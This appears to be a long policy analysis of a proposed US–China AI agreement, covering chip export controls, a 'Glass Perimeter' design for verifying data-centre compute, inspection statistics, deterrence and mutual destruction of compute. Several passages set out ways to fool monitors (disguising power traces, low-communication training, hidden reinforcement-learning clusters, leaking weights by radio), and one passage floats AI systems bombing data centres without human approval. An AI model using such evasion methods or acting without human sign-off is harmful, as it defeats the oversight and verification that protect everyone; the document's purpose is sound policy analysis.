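An amnesty might bring many smuggled chips into the open. Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is legal within China, so the owners have more to fear from American penalties than from their own government. The United States could promise not to punish anyone who registered smuggled chips and moved them to a declared data centre. American politicians would dislike rewarding people who had broken American law, but the United States would learn where the chips were.

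### Export controls and tracking laws

Kokotajlo would either enforce the export controls properly or repeal them, and the United States is trying to enforce them. Business Today reports that prosecutors under the Trump administration have charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* describes the largest case, in which prosecutors accuse three people associated with the server maker Super Micro of helping divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. No court has yet ruled on those allegations.

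Congress also wants to track chips after they leave the country. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported on 4 December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to add three bills to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed:

- The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips sent abroad.
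- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months.
- The Match Act would further restrict sales to China of the machines that make chips.

An industry group that includes Nvidia called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has since announced that it will require some cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can locate its processors for government audits.

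The Chip Security Act may produce fairly weak checks. The version a House committee passed in March 2026 would have given the Commerce Department up to a year to impose them and would have accepted "periodic" audits. Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can prepare for them. Nuclear inspectors make short-notice visits for the same reason.

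Export controls also have to deal with chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Kasanmascheff explains in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that, since 19 November 2026, a Commerce Department rule has required licences for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply a lot of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Under a decentralised agreement, the country hosting the data centre would declare those chips, so countries such as Malaysia and Singapore would have to take part in the accounting even if they had no frontier companies.

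Tracking would give the two sides practice with tools that an agreement needs, but it could also drive customers away from American chips. According to Townhall, Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles in 1998, and foreign manufacturers responded by advertising satellites with no American parts. If chip buyers turned to Huawei for the same reason, American tracking would cover fewer of the world's chips. The tracking data would also go to Washington, not Beijing, and would leave out the chips inside the United States, which China would most want to count.

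## How could each side check what a declared data centre is running?

Once a country has declared a data centre, the other members know where its chips are, but not what the chips are doing. The same chips can switch from answering customers' questions to training a forbidden model within a day. Foreign inspectors could find out by reading all the data that passes through the data centre, but then they could also copy the company's models and its customers' data. The host country could instead hand over reports from its own equipment, but it could program that equipment to give false reports.

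Buying the equipment from somebody else would not help much, because there is no chipmaker that both sides trust. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how researchers hid a flaw in a chip by altering the impurities in its silicon, a change that even an electron microscope would probably miss. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

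Some rules would be harder to check than others. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the division of compute between training and serving as something governments could check now or in the near future. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that governments could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. The two assessments are compatible if the first is about rough totals and the second about detailed rules. Cankaya doubts that rough totals would be enough, because they would not reveal, for example, whether a model reasoned in neuralese or whether a company was using an unapproved model.

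### What each method can detect

| Method | What it can detect | What it could miss | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human inspectors** | Extra cables, missing chips, opened equipment | What the chips compute | Arms inspectors have done similar work for decades |
| **Limits on network speed** | Nothing by themselves, but they slow training that needs chips to exchange a lot of data | Training that needs little exchange | Possible with existing equipment, but with little evidence from frontier-scale training |
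| **Power and heat sensors** | Rough patterns of activity | Training disguised as other work | Available, but easy to fool |
| **Features built into chips** | Which program a chip ran, if its secret key is safe | Programs run after somebody steals the key | Partly on sale, but rivals have little reason to trust them |
| **Re-running samples of the work** | Whether the declared model produced the recorded answers | Work that leaves no record | Demonstrated in software, but not as a secure system |

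An operator could easily disguise its work from power sensors. In one informal experiment, an AI system trained a small neural network while varying the size of each calculation, so that a graph of the chip's power use traced the outline of a reclining man. The network still improved. An operator could presumably use the same method to make training look like ordinary customer traffic.

Limits on network speed are harder to evade. During ordinary training, thousands of chips exchange updates to the model every few seconds, whereas a chip serving customers mostly receives and sends text. Plan A would therefore remove the fast network that connects the racks (cabinets of chips) in a serving centre. If inspectors also limited each rack's remaining connection to 10 megabytes a second, sending one full update to a model with a trillion weights would take about 28 hours, at one byte per weight.

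But researchers have found ways to train with much less communication. In one run that trained a 72-billion-parameter model on scattered machines, each group of chips sent an update only once every 30 steps and compressed it 146-fold. If the same method worked for a model with a trillion parameters, each update would take about 46 minutes to send after perhaps 5 minutes of computing. Training would be roughly ten times slower but still possible.

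The most convenient solution would be chips that sign a statement about each program they run. This method fails if the chipmaker gives the signing keys to its own government, so China would have to trust Nvidia and the United States would have to trust Huawei.

### The Glass Perimeter

Cankaya proposes adding monitoring equipment to existing data centres without requiring either side to trust the other's chips. The equipment would let American inspectors, for example, check whether a Chinese data centre that may only serve approved models is complying. The design is nicknamed "Glass Perimeter" because the parts that both sides must trust are mostly simple optical components.

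The operator first divides the chips into groups of a few hundred, each large enough to run a model by itself. Guards, cameras and sensors help ensure that data enters or leaves a group only through monitored fibre-optic cables. On each cable, an optical splitter sends some of the light to an American device. The simplest kind of splitter is two glass fibres fused together. It has no electronics in which to hide a program, and both sides can examine it under a microscope.

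The American device then calculates a short string of digits, called a fingerprint or hash, from each slice of data that passes. Changing one letter of the data changes the whole fingerprint, and nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the data. The device does not detect whether a slice contains part of a conversation or part of a software update, and it sends only fingerprints out of the building.

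China would still worry that the device was being used to smuggle out secrets. A second splitter gives the Chinese operator a copy of everything the device sends, and the operator recalculates the fingerprints from its own records. A spy could also hide a message in the timing or colour of the light, so Chinese equipment converts the outgoing signal into electricity and then back into new light with new timing. Another splitter lets the American device confirm that the Chinese equipment has not altered the fingerprints.

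The operator stores the original data and lists what each run of fingerprints represents, such as a customer's question and the model's answer. Hours or months later, the Americans choose some fingerprints at random and demand to check the data behind them. The operator cannot substitute a more innocent conversation, because its fingerprint would not match the one the Americans already have.

The check takes place in a sealed room inside the data centre. The room holds at least three computer systems, one trusted by China, one by the United States and one by a third party. The operator gives all three the original data, the model and the settings it used. Each system confirms that the data match the fingerprint, then runs the model again to see whether it produces the same answer.

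The American system could even use a fast Chinese chip to redo the calculation. A small, simple American computer would give the chip the customer's question but withhold the recorded answer. Without that answer, the chip could produce a match only by doing the calculation.

Finally, the three systems compare their conclusions. If they agree that the work followed the rules, they release a signed verdict that contains little more than the fingerprints they checked. If they disagree, they release no verdict and the two governments investigate. The operator fails the check outright if it cannot produce the original data.

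Running the model again has to give exactly the same answer. But chips round off numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit, and that tiny difference may eventually change a word. The operator therefore has to record details such as how many requests the chip was handling at once. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) showed that software could use such records to reproduce the rounding errors of several types of Nvidia chip without needing the same chip.

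Mathematical methods might eventually replace the sealed room. Lawfare describes methods that let one party run an agreed program on private data and prove to another that the result is correct, without revealing the data. One version, a zero-knowledge proof, would let China prove that an approved model had produced an answer while keeping both the model and the conversation secret. Cankaya treats this as a backup because the proofs take a lot of computing. In one demonstration, a single chip needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters.

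### How many checks are enough?

The inspectors can check only a tiny fraction of the work, but they can learn a lot from a random sample. If a share *p* of the records comes from forbidden work, one random check has a 1 − *p* chance of missing it, and *n* checks have a 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of finding at least one forbidden record. This assumes that the inspectors recognise every forbidden record they check.

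| Random checks | Chance of finding cheating if 1% of the work is forbidden | Chance if 0.1% is forbidden | Share that a clean result rules out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | Above 3% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | Above 1% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 63% | Above 0.3% |
| 3,000 | Nearly 100% | 95% | Above 0.1% |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | More than 99.9% | Above 0.03% |

If 300 random checks find no forbidden work, such work probably makes up less than about 1% of the total. If the share were 1% or higher, the checks would miss it no more than about 5% of the time. The size of the data centre hardly affects these figures.

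But 1% of a large data centre's computing is still a lot. Cankaya gives the example of a site with 200,000 chips that handles 17 billion requests a day. One per cent of that is 2,000 chips and 170 million requests. Across a country with 10 million H100-equivalents, 1% would be 100,000, about two thirds as much compute as the hidden stock that Plan A's supporters expect to miss. To rule out more than 1,000 H100-equivalents of forbidden work, inspectors would need about 30,000 checks that all found nothing forbidden. That would still be only one in 28 million of a day's requests if chips across the country handled requests at the same rate as those in the example.

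Inspectors are also more likely to catch forbidden work the longer it runs. If they make 300 checks a day and 0.1% of the work is forbidden, they have a 26% chance of finding it on the first day and a 95% chance within ten days. A project that uses a small share of the chips needs a long time to train anything large, so it has to go undetected through many days of checks. Cankaya thinks imperfect monitoring could be enough because a single mistake would expose a cheater.

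Forbidden work is less likely to be found if the checks are unreliable. Suppose 0.1% of the work is forbidden, and the software in the sealed room recognises it only half the time. 3,000 checks would then have a 78% chance of finding it, down from 95%. If the operator can disguise the forbidden work every time, more checks will not help.

#### Work that leaves no record

Random checks cover only the data that crosses the monitored cables. A group of chips could train a model while sending out almost nothing, so the training would use a large share of the computing but produce a tiny share of the fingerprints. The chips would have capacity to spare, because generating answers typically uses less than half of a chip's capacity for arithmetic. The rest of the time, the chip is mostly waiting for data from its memory.

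Inspectors could compare the work in the records with the work the chips could have done, although idle capacity makes this difficult. They could also make the operator clear the chips' memory from time to time, which would destroy a half-trained model. To prove the memory was clear, the operator would fill it with random data and quickly answer questions about what was stored where. Cankaya estimates that clearing the main memory of a group of chips would take tens of minutes and clearing its storage drives would take hours.

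A cheater would also need to get the finished model out, perhaps by radio or as faint signals on the power cables. Cankaya thinks filters and jamming could keep such leaks below a few kilobits a second. These defences would protect a model much better than an idea. At one kilobit a second, sending a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years, but sending a 10-kilobyte description of a better training method would take only 80 seconds.

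#### False alarms

Some checks would fail even if nobody cheated, because of a broken chip or a software error. Suppose this happens once in 100,000 checks. If inspectors make 3,000 checks a day at each of 100 sites, they will get about three false alarms every day. Treating each one as a breach would soon destroy the agreement, but ignoring them all would let a cheater blame its failures on faulty equipment.

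Cankaya therefore wants a long period of testing to learn which faults are normal, followed by an agreed series of increasingly intrusive investigations. The first step might be to repeat the calculation on different machines, and a later step might be to let people from both countries examine the original data. He does not specify the procedure, which would be difficult to negotiate because the later steps would reveal the secrets that the sealed room protects.

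### Why training is harder to check

Inspectors can check each of a model's answers separately. To do this, they need the model, the question and a few settings. Even a question as long as several books takes up only about two megabytes, and the calculation fits within one group of chips.

Training is a long chain of calculations in which each step starts from the result of the last. To repeat one step, inspectors would need the half-trained model and the other values stored at that point, which one researcher puts at 10–20 terabytes for a recent large Chinese model. They might also need thousands of chips. The operator would have to save the model and these values often enough for inspectors to start near any randomly chosen step, but saving them after every step would take an enormous amount of storage.

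Monitoring equipment would also have more to do during training, because the chips exchange data over a much faster internal network. Cankaya would either put the whole cluster inside one perimeter or install devices that could sample the internal traffic. In an online discussion of his draft, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, he suggests choosing fibres at random so that the operator could not predict which one the inspectors would watch. The discussion also raises the possibility of verifying serving first and relying on later audits of finished models until inspectors can verify training.

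The large difference between training a model and answering questions with it may help with these checks. One proposal would limit how much data and computing any single job at a serving centre could use. The limits would leave plenty of room for an ordinary question but too little for a training step. A cheater would have to split the training into very small pieces and somehow carry the model's changes from one piece to the next.

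Plan A makes some sense in this light, because it puts most chips in serving centres, where checks of this kind work best, and publishes the training centres' records. But inspectors would still need to know that those records were complete, and the equipment is least ready to check that. For some years, inspectors would probably have to rely more on people living at the training sites, who could compare the published records with what the machines seemed to be doing.

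The distinction between serving and training also leaves a loophole. In reinforcement learning, the model's attempts at a task can take most of the computing, and they look like ordinary serving. A country could have its declared centres produce the attempts with an approved model, then use a much smaller hidden cluster to adjust the model in favour of the successful ones. Every answer would pass the re-running test, so inspectors would have to examine the answers' content to work out what they were for.

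### What exists and what it would cost

The Glass Perimeter is a design. Researchers have demonstrated some of its parts, but usually for easier jobs.

| Part | What people have built or shown | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Copying network traffic** | Companies sell the equipment, and the Frankfurt stock exchange uses 60 such devices | A version safe from two rival governments |
| **Re-running answers exactly** | Cankaya's software worked across several types of Nvidia chip, and he has tested the approach on a model with 4 billion parameters | A fast version for frontier models |
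| **Removing hidden signals** | Researchers at Rice University reprogrammed a commercial network switch to do it | A simple device that nobody can reprogram |
| **Clearing memory** | Amodo Design, a hardware firm, has run first tests | Faster clearing, especially of storage drives |
| **The sealed room** | Arms-control laboratories built simpler systems that gave yes-or-no answers about nuclear warheads | A room that can run large AI models |
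| **Zero-knowledge proofs** | Researchers have produced them for a model with 13 billion parameters | Proofs that reproduce rounding errors exactly at frontier scale |

Amodo Design has also published a progress report on the whole approach. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* summarises the report as finding that the basic algorithms have advanced a great deal, but almost everything else needed for a working system has not. Amodo graded the security of the re-running computers, the installation of the monitoring devices and the physical protection of the sites as not on track. Nobody had started trying to break the re-running system. *Fides*, an open-source project that tests some of the monitoring software, reports that only four of Amodo's 17 or so areas of work were active.

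Some of the gaps look fairly easy to close. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), whose contact author is Cankaya, estimates that a demonstration version of the fingerprinting device would cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers. Other gaps are less predictable. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya points out that splitting the light on a training cluster's fastest cables may leave the signal too weak, and that factories would have to make secure devices in large numbers. He recommends starting with a demonstration at a serving centre.

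Kokotajlo estimates that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars. Cankaya thinks governments and companies would accept a system costing less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and preferably less than 1%. For 10 million H100s at $40,000 each, 1% would be $4 billion and 10% would be $40 billion. Kokotajlo's figure is plausible if the equipment costs close to 1% as much as the chips, but 1% is a target rather than a manufacturer's price. Guards, inspectors and replacement parts would add to the cost every year.

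Even $40 billion would be small beside what AI companies spend on data centres, so the main constraint may be time. Harack and colleagues have in mind five years of serious effort, which would end in 2031 if it had begun in 2026. That would be two years after the deal in Plan A's scenario, and even longer after Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated AI research. Governments that signed a deal in 2029 would have to start with human inspectors, network limits and whatever monitoring devices were ready. They could test those devices at their own data centres now, without a treaty.

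### Could governments use the equipment to spy on people?

The critic who called Plan A half a deal is also alarmed by its effect on privacy. If most work and much of private life come to depend on AI, equipment that can examine everything AI systems do could show a government almost everything its citizens do. The worry is reasonable, because similar commercial equipment is already used for wiretapping. One American firm has installed it at about 100 telephone and internet companies so that they can comply with surveillance orders.

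Plan A does promise some privacy. According to the critic, it sets three worldwide limits on compute used for serving:

- Up to 100,000 H100-equivalents could run with zero data retention, which means that the company does not store the conversation.
- Up to 100 million could run with "probabilistic" zero retention, presumably meaning that the company keeps only a random sample of conversations.
- Up to 100 billion could run with no promise of deletion.

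The critic concludes that the vast majority of computing would have no such protection. That would eventually be true, but not in the plan's earlier years. At one point in the scenario, the world has 200 million H100-equivalents. The first limit would then cover only 0.05% of them, but the second could cover half. If the stock doubled every year, it would reach 100 billion in about nine years, and the two limits together would cover only about 0.1% of it.

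Plan A's promise to keep serving centres mostly private is compatible with these limits, but it offers less privacy than it seems to. The company can still have a copy of a conversation that is hidden from the public and foreign governments.

The Glass Perimeter has a similar weakness because it does not protect people's conversations from their own government. Cankaya assumes that the host government and its companies may be working together, because his aim is to catch them if they cheat. The design does protect conversations well against the foreign government, whose computer would sit in a sealed room, receive perhaps one conversation in several million, and be able to send out only a verdict.

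The system also needs the operator to keep records. Nobody can re-run an answer after the company has deleted the question, so a conversation with zero retention could not be checked later. The two governments could shorten the period for checks to a day or so and let the company delete everything afterwards, but they could then no longer search old records with better software, which Cankaya considers one of the system's advantages.

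How much the inspectors need to read depends on the rules. A computer can check that an approved model produced an answer just by repeating the calculation. But checking that nobody used the model for fraud or a covert influence campaign, two of Cankaya's examples of forbidden uses, requires analysing what the conversation says. Software that can recognise a covert influence campaign could probably recognise an opposition campaign too, and the cross-checks in the sealed room would not stop the two governments from using it for that if both wanted to.

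Kokotajlo replied that surveillance could be even worse without Plan A, because the plan's broad diffusion and published research would make abuses harder to hide. He also conceded that the plan would still work reasonably well with much more zero-retention serving and without its ban on releasing model weights.

Another defender pointed out that the American government can already, in theory, read conversations with AI models that run on large companies' servers, and that few people run models on their own machines. If companies in several countries had similar models, they would also have a reason to compete on privacy. European governments, for example, would want a service that could handle state secrets without other governments reading them.

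The critic doubts that Europe would give foreign citizens the same protection. He also compares private AI to strong encryption, which benefits even people who never use it, because the option exists and those who do use it do not stand out. Another reader objects that the government currently has to ask a company for its records and give a reason, whereas Plan A would build the means of access into the hardware.

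Astral Codex Ten predicts that regulating AI chips would have little effect on freedom in general, and would mostly make the chip industry more annoying to work in, moving it from about the middle of American industries for annoyance to around the 95th percentile. That is a fair answer to people who fear they would need a licence for a laptop, but it doesn't address who could read their conversations.

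A harder objection is that the governments negotiating the agreement would have little reason to include the privacy rules. Each would insist on inspecting the other's chips, but neither would lose much if both stored their citizens' conversations. Kokotajlo accepts that the United States and China could begin with Plan A and move to a more authoritarian version, but says the same is true of the other plans.

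The sealed room could make such a change harder to hide. Its computers can be set to run only programs that both governments have signed. The agreement could also require the governments to publish each program, so that people could see what the inspectors were looking for, and to obtain a third signature, perhaps from a court or a privacy regulator. These measures would not stop a government from reading the stored conversations outside the room, so citizens would also need their own country's law to limit what companies keep and who may ask for it.

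## What would deter a country from breaking the agreement?

A country could break a decentralised agreement in three ways. It could cheat in secret, perhaps by training a forbidden model on hidden chips. It could openly continue a forbidden project despite other countries' complaints. Or it could withdraw because of a conflict that has little to do with AI, such as a war over Taiwan.

Secret, open and wartime breaches need different deterrents. A government worries mainly about discovery if it cheats in secret and about the penalty if it cheats openly. A government at war may care about neither, because it already expects its enemies to do it as much harm as they can.

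### From protests to chip embargoes

Members would normally start with the mildest response that might work. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that they would use ordinary diplomatic tools, such as tariffs, extra trade controls and leaving a country out of the next Olympics, and would destroy compute only if everything else failed.

| Response | How soon it hurts | What the offender loses | What the other side loses |
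|---|---|---|---|
| **Private protest and a demand for extra inspections** | Days | Some privacy | Almost nothing |
| **Publishing the evidence and ending joint safety research** | Days | Reputation and help with safety | The same research |
| **Tariffs and bans on AI products** | Weeks or months | Foreign customers | Cheap imports, and exports if the offender retaliates |
| **An embargo on new chips and spare parts** | Months | Growth in compute | Chip sales |
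| **Stopping or destroying chips** | Minutes to days | Most of the compute built under the agreement | Most of its own |

The United States and China have already used trade measures against each other. In April 2025 the United States raised its tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145%. China raised its own to 125% and restricted exports of rare-earth magnets, which carmakers need for motors. Some car factories outside China soon ran short of magnets, and in May the two governments suspended most of the new tariffs. Trade measures can therefore get both countries to negotiate quickly, but neither can expect to use them without being harmed itself.

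An embargo on chips would be a more precise penalty. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A begins by putting the supply of new chips under joint American and Chinese control, so either government could presumably hold up the other's deliveries. If the world's stock kept doubling every seven months, a country that received no chips for a year would end the year with about 30% of the compute it would otherwise have had. But it would keep every chip it already owned, so an embargo would hardly affect a forbidden project that needed only a few weeks.

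Penalties also have to be larger when cheating is harder to detect. Suppose a secret project is worth 100 to a government if it succeeds, and discovery ends the project and brings a penalty. In the earlier example, a slow covert project had a 97% chance of being discovered, so a penalty of just over 3 would be enough to make the expected loss from cheating exceed the expected gain. The penalty would have to exceed 113 for a middling project, which had a 47% chance of discovery, and 335 for a fast one, which had a 23% chance. No government would see a tariff as three times as bad as winning a race to superintelligence is good, so members worried about fast covert projects would gain more from better detection than from harsher punishment.

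### What happened with Iran and New START

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran contained an unusually strong automatic penalty, which diplomats called the "snapback". Iran accepted inspections and limits on enriching uranium, and the United Nations lifted its sanctions. The negotiators worried that Russia or China would veto any attempt to bring the sanctions back, so they agreed that sanctions would return 30 days after a participant complained of a serious breach unless the Security Council voted to keep them off. Any permanent member could veto that vote.

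On 28 August 2025, Britain, France and Germany triggered the procedure in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal for restoring UN sanctions. Russia and China proposed a six-month delay, but only four of the Security Council's fifteen members voted for it, and the sanctions returned at the end of September. So a penalty can take effect over the objections of two great powers if the countries in an agreement accept the procedure beforehand.

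The snapback of UN sanctions did much less to change Iran's behaviour. The United States had left the agreement and restored its own sanctions in 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019. By the time the Europeans acted in 2025, American sanctions had already done most of the economic damage that UN sanctions could do, and Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites. After the snapback, Iran abandoned an inspection arrangement it had made only weeks before, and inspectors could not account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade. Russia and China refused to recognise the UN sanctions.

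An AI agreement could borrow the procedure. For example, chip deliveries to a country might stop 30 days after a complaint unless most other members voted to continue them. Each government would give the order to its own exporters, so no global authority would be needed. But the Iranian case suggests that the penalty works best while the accused country still has something to lose, and that a powerful member can ruin the agreement by leaving first.

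New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, broke down because of the war in Ukraine. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in 2022 Russia refused to let them resume. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, blaming American support for Ukraine, although the treaty had no clause allowing a suspension. The United States stopped sending Russia data about its own forces, but it had few other penalties to threaten because it had already imposed sweeping sanctions over the invasion.

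Russia promised to keep to the numerical limits anyway, and it seems to have done so fairly closely. American officials later judged that it might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

The two governments could do without missile inspections for a while because missiles take years to build and each side can watch the other's silos by satellite. A declared data centre, by contrast, can change what it is running within a day. If China expelled American inspectors during a crisis over Taiwan, the United States might have to assume that the AI race had restarted that week, even if China had only meant to protest.

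### The dry-tinder problem

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argues in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that a renewed race could also be more dangerous than the original one. Plan A holds back new training methods but lets companies keep building data centres. Most of the new chips do harmless work while the agreement lasts, but companies can turn all of them to automating AI research if it collapses. Davidson compares this to a city that halts a fire at its gates and then builds huge structures out of dry wood to study it.

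If compute doubled every seven months, it would grow about 116-fold in four years. Plan A projects that compute will grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, so a hundredfold increase would make it about 25 times as fast.

| Compute compared with the start of the deal | When it reaches that level | Length of an explosion that would have taken a year | Length if 10% of the work cannot go any faster |
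|---|---|---|---|
| 16 times | After four years of doubling once a year | 53 days | 84 days |
| 100 times | By 2033 in Plan A's projections | 15 days | 50 days |
| 116 times | After four years of doubling every seven months | 13 days | 48 days |
| 10,000 times | By 2040 in Plan A's projections | 14 hours | 37 days |

The last column accounts for a reader's objection, in the online discussion of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, that some steps take a fixed time however many chips a company has. If researchers have to wait a week for an experiment's result, more compute does not shorten the wait. The 10% is an invented figure, but even a small share of such work rules out an intelligence explosion that lasts a single day. One could still happen in a month or two, which would leave governments very little time to react.

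Davidson describes two more conditions that could make a race easier to start. Companies in Plan A publish new methods, and governments then forbid the dangerous ones, so a country that left the agreement could start using all the forbidden methods at once. The number of companies and countries with enough chips for a fast intelligence explosion would also grow through the 2030s. A government that thinks a rival could reach superintelligence in two weeks has a reason to start its own intelligence explosion first.

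How much this matters depends on how dangerous the original race was. Davidson accepts that if an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it a hundred times faster can hardly make things worse. The problem is most serious for moderate optimists, who might think a shortage of compute would have prevented an intelligence explosion altogether. In that case, the agreement itself would create the danger.

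One reviewer of Plan A doubts that speed is a major cause of the risk. He thinks more depends on how well researchers can align AI systems when the intelligence explosion starts, and they would have learned a great deal during the years of the agreement. That knowledge would help, but researchers would also need time to apply it to each new system, and a faster explosion would give them less time.

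### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A's solution is to let each country destroy the other's newer chips, which would put both back roughly where they were before the deal. In an example Kokotajlo gave 80,000 Hours, the leading projects are a year from superintelligence in 2029 but perhaps only a month away in 2033 because of all the new compute. Destroying the new chips would lengthen that month to something closer to a year.

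He describes two ways of doing it and would use both.

#### Chips that need a code

Engineers could design new chips to stop working unless they regularly received a code from the rival country. American chips would need codes from China, and Chinese chips would need codes from the United States. Either government could then shut down the other's new chips without military force by withholding its codes.

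The two sides would have to choose how long each code lasted. If a code kept a chip running for 30 days, a country could complete a 13-day intelligence explosion after receiving its last code. Codes that lasted a day would prevent that, but a broken cable or a cyberattack could then stop a large part of the economy within a day.

Each government would also worry that the other had secretly built a way around the lock, because there is no chipmaker that both trust. A chip that had been stopped but not destroyed might work again if someone found a way to restart it.

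#### Data centres in third countries

The cruder method is for each country to build its data centres where the rival's troops can reach them. In Plan A, the United States builds in Mongolia, next to China, and China builds in Canada, next to the United States. If the agreement collapsed, each army would try to seize the other country's sites, and the staff would presumably wreck their own chips to stop the enemy from taking them.

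Kokotajlo thinks this would be much less likely to start a world war than the alternative. If the American data centres were in Northern Virginia, China would have to fire missiles at the outskirts of Washington to destroy them. He wants the destruction of compute to be an "off-ramp" from such a war.

Mongolia would be an awkward place for the American sites. It lies between China and Russia, so nearly every cable and spare part would have to cross one of them, and China could cripple the sites without sending troops. In the mid-2020s, Mongolia's power stations could supply at most about 2 gigawatts, but 10 million H100 chips would need around 13. The Chinese sites in Canada would have better access to power and the sea.

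The hosts might refuse, as the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, suggested Canadians would. Kokotajlo replied that other countries could replace them and that many would want to. Mongolia, which has almost no AI industry, could ask for access to the research records or part-ownership of the data centres, and would also gain the power to seize them. Friedman complains that the plan treats the two hosts as convenient locations. Kokotajlo expects hard bargaining over who gets the power to destroy compute, and says it is very plausible that the bargaining would not produce a good deal.

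#### What destruction would leave behind

Destroying a country's data centres would not be enough if the chip factories survived, because the country could soon build more data centres. Davidson points out that robots could also rebuild the factories. Plan A therefore puts chip factories and robots in special zones that the rival can destroy too. Davidson says that carrying out this threat would in practice mean destroying most of the physical economy.

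Each country would keep a reserve of chips equal to what it had before the deal. The United States would own 80% of the world's reserve and China 8%. In the plan's figures for 2040, the United States has 35% of the compute in use and China has 20%. If that compute were destroyed and only the reserves remained, China would go from having more than half as much compute as the United States to having a tenth as much.

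If the agreement collapsed, Chinese companies would still know the best published methods, and they would probably have caught up in chip design. Davidson worries that China would then be more likely to win a new race than it is today, especially if nobody destroyed any compute. Destroying compute is a response to open defiance and withdrawal. It does little against secret cheating, because a covert project's hidden chips would not depend on the codes or sit in the special zones.

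### Would a government go through with it?

Nuclear deterrence works because a country that launches its missiles can expect missiles in return. Davidson argues that under an AI agreement, the same logic would protect the country that broke it. If the United States broke the agreement, China would know that destroying American data centres would mean losing its own, so it would have a strong reason not to attack. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that has already done terrible damage, whereas China would have to give up its prosperity to prevent damage that might never happen.

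Destroying compute would bring back the original race, which carries its own risk of disaster. The bargaining example left out that risk. It counted a disaster as a loss of 10,000 and the destruction of compute as a loss of 1,000, so destroying compute made sense if the risk of disaster was above 10%. If the race carries a 15% risk, China gains by destroying compute only if the American project seems more than 25% likely to end in disaster. Once the economy depends so heavily on AI that losing compute is a loss of 3,000, the threshold rises to 45%. China would then rationally tolerate an American project that Chinese experts thought was 40% likely to cause a disaster.

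Kokotajlo agrees that the costs are huge and says they should be. He doesn't want a country to be able to do something extremely threatening and get away with it, but he also doesn't want governments to delete each other's compute over a tariff. If China thought the United States was about to use superintelligence to conquer the world, it would accept the economic damage. Countries would handle anything less frightening through ordinary diplomacy.

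This reply works when the danger is obvious, but the difficult cases are those where the danger is in doubt, such as one Kokotajlo describes. A new American president is enthusiastic about AI, and some companies say that recent safety research lets them build superintelligence safely. Other governments are not convinced, but they think things will probably be fine and fear the economic damage too much to act, so the United States goes ahead. Kokotajlo considers this better than the present situation, because the world has had several extra years to do research and criticise the companies' arguments. That may be true, but the threat has still not deterred the United States.

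#### Speed and false alarms

Even a determined government might act too late. If the intelligence explosion takes two weeks, several days of checking the evidence and several more of debate could use up half that time. Meanwhile, the country breaking the agreement could copy its model weights to another site, disable the locks on its chips or fly in soldiers to defend its data centres. Davidson suggests keeping each country's armed forces well away from its data centres abroad, and training AI systems everywhere to refuse to search for weaknesses in the monitoring equipment.

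He also suggests, more drastically, that highly reliable AI systems could bomb the data centres as soon as they detected a violation, without human approval. This would make the threat believable, but a mistake could destroy much of the world economy. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report a false alarm. A dangerous training run would be harder to recognise than a missile launch, and the monitoring equipment could produce false alarms every day.

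Friedman thinks vulnerable data centres could make a crisis worse in several ways, including through false alarms. Nuclear powers can wait before acting because they keep some of their missiles on submarines that would survive a surprise attack. Data centres that a rival can easily seize or sabotage give their owner a reason to act before it loses them.

The codes could give governments a less drastic option. China could withhold them for two days while inspectors looked into an alarm, then let the chips start again if the alarm was false. The United States would probably withhold its own codes in return, so both economies would suffer. But both could recover from a two-day stoppage, whereas seized and wrecked data centres would take years to replace.

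#### Using the threat in other quarrels

The critic who called Plan A half a deal thinks governments would hesitate to sign because a rival could use the threat of destroying everyone's compute for purposes other than stopping dangerous AI. China might decide that its economy depends less on AI than America's does and trigger the destruction to gain an advantage. Or Chinese leaders might fear that an unstable American president would trigger it for no good reason. The critic adds that the less clear the signs of a dangerous AI project are, the more a leader should expect somebody to misuse the threat.

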